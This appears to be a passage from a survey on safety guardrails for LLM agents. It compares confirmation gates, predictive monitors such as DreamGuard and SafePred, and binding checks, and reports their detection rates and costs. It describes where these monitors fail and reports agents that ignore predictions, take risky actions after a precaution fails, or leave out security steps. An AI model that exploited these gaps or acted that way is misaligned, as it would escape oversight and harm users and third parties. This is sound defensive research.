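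Kovalenko and Redchych explain that the model had never seen the labels, only each tool's name, description and parameters. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before doing anything irreversible. When they added the labels to the descriptions and varied the tools' names during training, the number of unconfirmed actions fell only from 24 to 19. Training on examples in which the model declines requests that the available tools can't serve raised the number to 64.

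Training can make a model better at its job but less careful with unfamiliar tools. A program outside the model avoids this problem because it can hold every call to a tool labelled "destructive" until the user agrees, whatever the tool's name, as long as the label is right.

### Predicting the consequences

Some calls are harmless alone but part of a harmful sequence. An agent may find an internal file, move it into a shared folder and then create a public link to the folder. Each step looks routine, but together they publish confidential data. Labels on individual tools don't show this, so researchers have built guardrails that try to predict what a run will lead to.

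SafePred, a guardrail from early 2026, uses a language model as its world model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, base their experiments on the same kind of loop:

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. The predictor reads the call, the history of the run and the safety rules. It predicts what the call will do next and what risks could follow later.
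3. A gate compares the predicted risk with a threshold. If the risk is low enough, the software runs the call.
4. Otherwise, the agent receives the prediction and proposes a different call, which goes through the same check. This continues until a call passes or the agent has used up its attempts.

For example, suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's names. The predictor predicts that publishing it will reveal private data, the gate blocks the call, and the agent removes the names and tries again.

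Running a large model before every call is slow. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, replace it with a small neural network that keeps a compact summary of the run and updates it at each step. From this summary, the network predicts two risks, that the proposed action is immediately hazardous and that the run is drifting towards a hazard. The program keeps both a long-term and a recent average of the drift risk. Leaving out some calibration weights, it combines the three numbers as

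$$S = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{now}})(1 - p_{\text{long}})(1 - p_{\text{recent}})$$

Suppose the agent is moving the internal file, with an immediate risk of 0.1, a long-term average of 0.5 and a recent average of 0.6. Then $S = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.82$. If the threshold is 0.8, the program pauses the agent before it can create the public link, even though moving a file is nearly harmless. If the immediate risk alone is high enough, the program blocks the action. DreamGuard doesn't ask for a revised call, so a false alarm interrupts the task.

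Lin and colleagues trained the network and set its thresholds on data from one benchmark, SafetyDrift. They then used the same settings on three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps before it. On ASSE-Security, it did so in only 34.8 per cent. Some of the difference may arise because the three benchmarks other than SafetyDrift contain more hazards that appear suddenly, but the higher rates of false alarms suggest that the thresholds don't transfer well.

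In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard achieved a safety rate of 72.9 per cent and a utility rate of 90.4 per cent, the best combination among the guardrails compared. It took about 25 milliseconds per call. Lin and colleagues measured 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred, which detected 37 per cent of the unsafe runs on SafetyDrift. SafePred is a competing method, however, and its designers might have set it up differently.

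### Advice and binding checks

Zhao and colleagues tested whether predictions themselves make agents safer by comparing three setups. In the first, the agent had no predictor. In the second, it could ask for a prediction but was free to ignore it. In the third, every relevant call had to pass a binding check. They used four models as agents, usually pairing each with a copy of the same model as the predictor.

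The experiments had two sets of tasks. In the digital workflows, the agent used office tools under rules about permissions and private information. In the household tasks, it controlled a simulated robot. The table shows the results for the digital workflows, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, binding | Completion, no prediction | Completion, binding |
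|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The binding check raised the safety score of all four models, but two of them completed noticeably less of their work. Advice helped some models and hurt others. Small differences may be due to chance, because Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4 in three sets of runs without prediction.

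In the household tasks, the binding check raised the share of runs that were successful and confirmed safe from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini. The share fell from 28 to 21 per cent for GLM and changed little for the other two models. A check that works for office tasks may therefore not work for household tasks, even with the same model.

The models often didn't use the predictor. In the digital workflows, they used it at least once in 25 to 47 per cent of runs. After a prediction, they usually changed their next action, but they replaced an unsafe action with a safe one in at most 20 per cent of the recorded cases. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the predictor in the household tasks.

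Binding checks also use more tokens, which are the words or parts of words that language models process. An average digital task took about 135,000 tokens without prediction and 850,000 with a binding check, 6.3 times as many. Household tasks took 3.2 times as many tokens with the check.

### How good are the predictions?

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well seven models could predict, from recorded runs, whether the current action or a particular later one would break a rule. Several models had high accuracy but missed many risks, so accuracy was a poor guide. For example, if 10 of 100 actions are dangerous, a predictor that never raises an alarm is right 90 per cent of the time but misses all 10.

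Most predictors were better at judging the current action than later ones. In the digital workflows, they predicted risks up to five actions ahead, and several detected a much smaller share of the risks that came after the current action. To predict a later violation, a model has to predict the agent's actions in the meantime as well as the tools' responses. But delayed harm is the main reason to use a predictor, since a simpler check can detect many immediate dangers.

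Zhao and colleagues next tested whether the content of a prediction matters. They kept the binding check for Qwen3.5-27B but altered the predictor's report. In one version, they replaced its explanation with irrelevant text. In another, they inverted the prediction, so the gate tended to block calls predicted to be safe and allow calls predicted to be dangerous. They also replaced the predictor with a sandbox, where the program tried each call first.

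| What the gate and agent received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Result from the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |

The inverted check, which reversed every verdict from the predictor, had the highest safety score. This is possible because the score subtracts penalties for breaking rules, and an agent that does nothing breaks none. The predictor labeled most calls safe, so the inverted check probably blocked most of them, leaving the agent little chance to do harm or finish its work.

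A designer who looked only at the safety score would choose the inverted check. The designer also needs to look at task completion, or can count the tasks that the agent finishes safely, as in the household tests. Comparing the method with a deliberately crude check would help too. In POLAR's airline tests, a near-total veto did as well as the full method. Without that comparison, the full method's gain would have looked like evidence for the scoring system.

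When irrelevant text replaced the predictor's explanation, the gate still used the predictor's original verdict on whether the call was risky. The experiment therefore shows that a high safety score didn't require the explanation, but it doesn't show that the verdict was useless. This qualifies Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that safety gains can survive without meaningful predictions. The explanation did seem to help the agent find an acceptable way to finish, since completion fell by about 10 points without it.

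Even the sandbox didn't prevent every violation. It showed what one call would do, but the agent could still misuse the result several steps later. In other runs, agents treated a prediction of zero risk as permission to go ahead without further checking. One household agent tried a precaution the predictor had suggested, found it was impossible, and took the risky action anyway.

### Steps the agent leaves out

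Checking each call can't catch a problem caused by a call the agent failed to make. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a "remember me" option to a website. It changed the login code, passed the tests and stopped. None of its actions was forbidden, but it never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login kept working.

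Feng and colleagues studied programming tasks in which the agent had produced working code. With GLM-5.3 as the agent, 56.9 per cent of the runs left out a necessary safety step and 30 per cent included a forbidden action. Another language model labelled these runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a separate set of 240 finished runs, whose labels human experts had reviewed, the best existing model found 49 per cent of the missing steps. A model that Feng and colleagues trained for this task found 57.5 per cent.

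Weld and Etzioni's "restore" constraints addressed part of this problem in 1994 by specifying conditions that had to hold again when the agent finished. A similar check could require approval before an agent declares a task finished. Feng and colleagues found that better reports of missing steps raised the share of tasks an agent completed securely from 6.5 to 15.1 per cent, a useful gain that still left most tasks without a secure solution.

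### The people at the other end

None of these checks models what other people want or how they will respond. POLAR treats a person who receives an email as just an outside destination with a score of 0, so an invitation to lunch and a notice of dismissal get the same score. Kovalenko and Redchych treat reaching another person as a reason to ask the user, but the user may not be the one who would be harmed. DreamGuard and the predictors that Zhao and colleagues tested can detect a breach of someone's privacy if a rule or a training example covers it, but they don't estimate how well off anyone will be afterwards.

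Other people can also prevent an undo that the check relies on. Suppose an agent cancels a seat on a nearly full flight, and the tool's entry lists rebooking as a way to undo this. If another passenger takes the seat first, the agent can't rebook it. POLAR reads the current state of the database before it approves the cancellation, but it doesn't predict what other customers will do.

Several agents can cause the same problem, deliberately or by accident. Chen's charge prevents one agent from lowering its charge by splitting a payment, but only if every part counts towards the same total. If ten agents with separate budgets each pay 100 dollars, and the charge is again $(E/100)^2$, each is charged 1. Their charges add up to 10, whereas a single agent paying 1,000 dollars would be charged 100. Chen therefore proposes adding up the payments of all agents under common control. This wouldn't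 cover agents with different owners, whose calls may be harmless individually but together empty a shared account.
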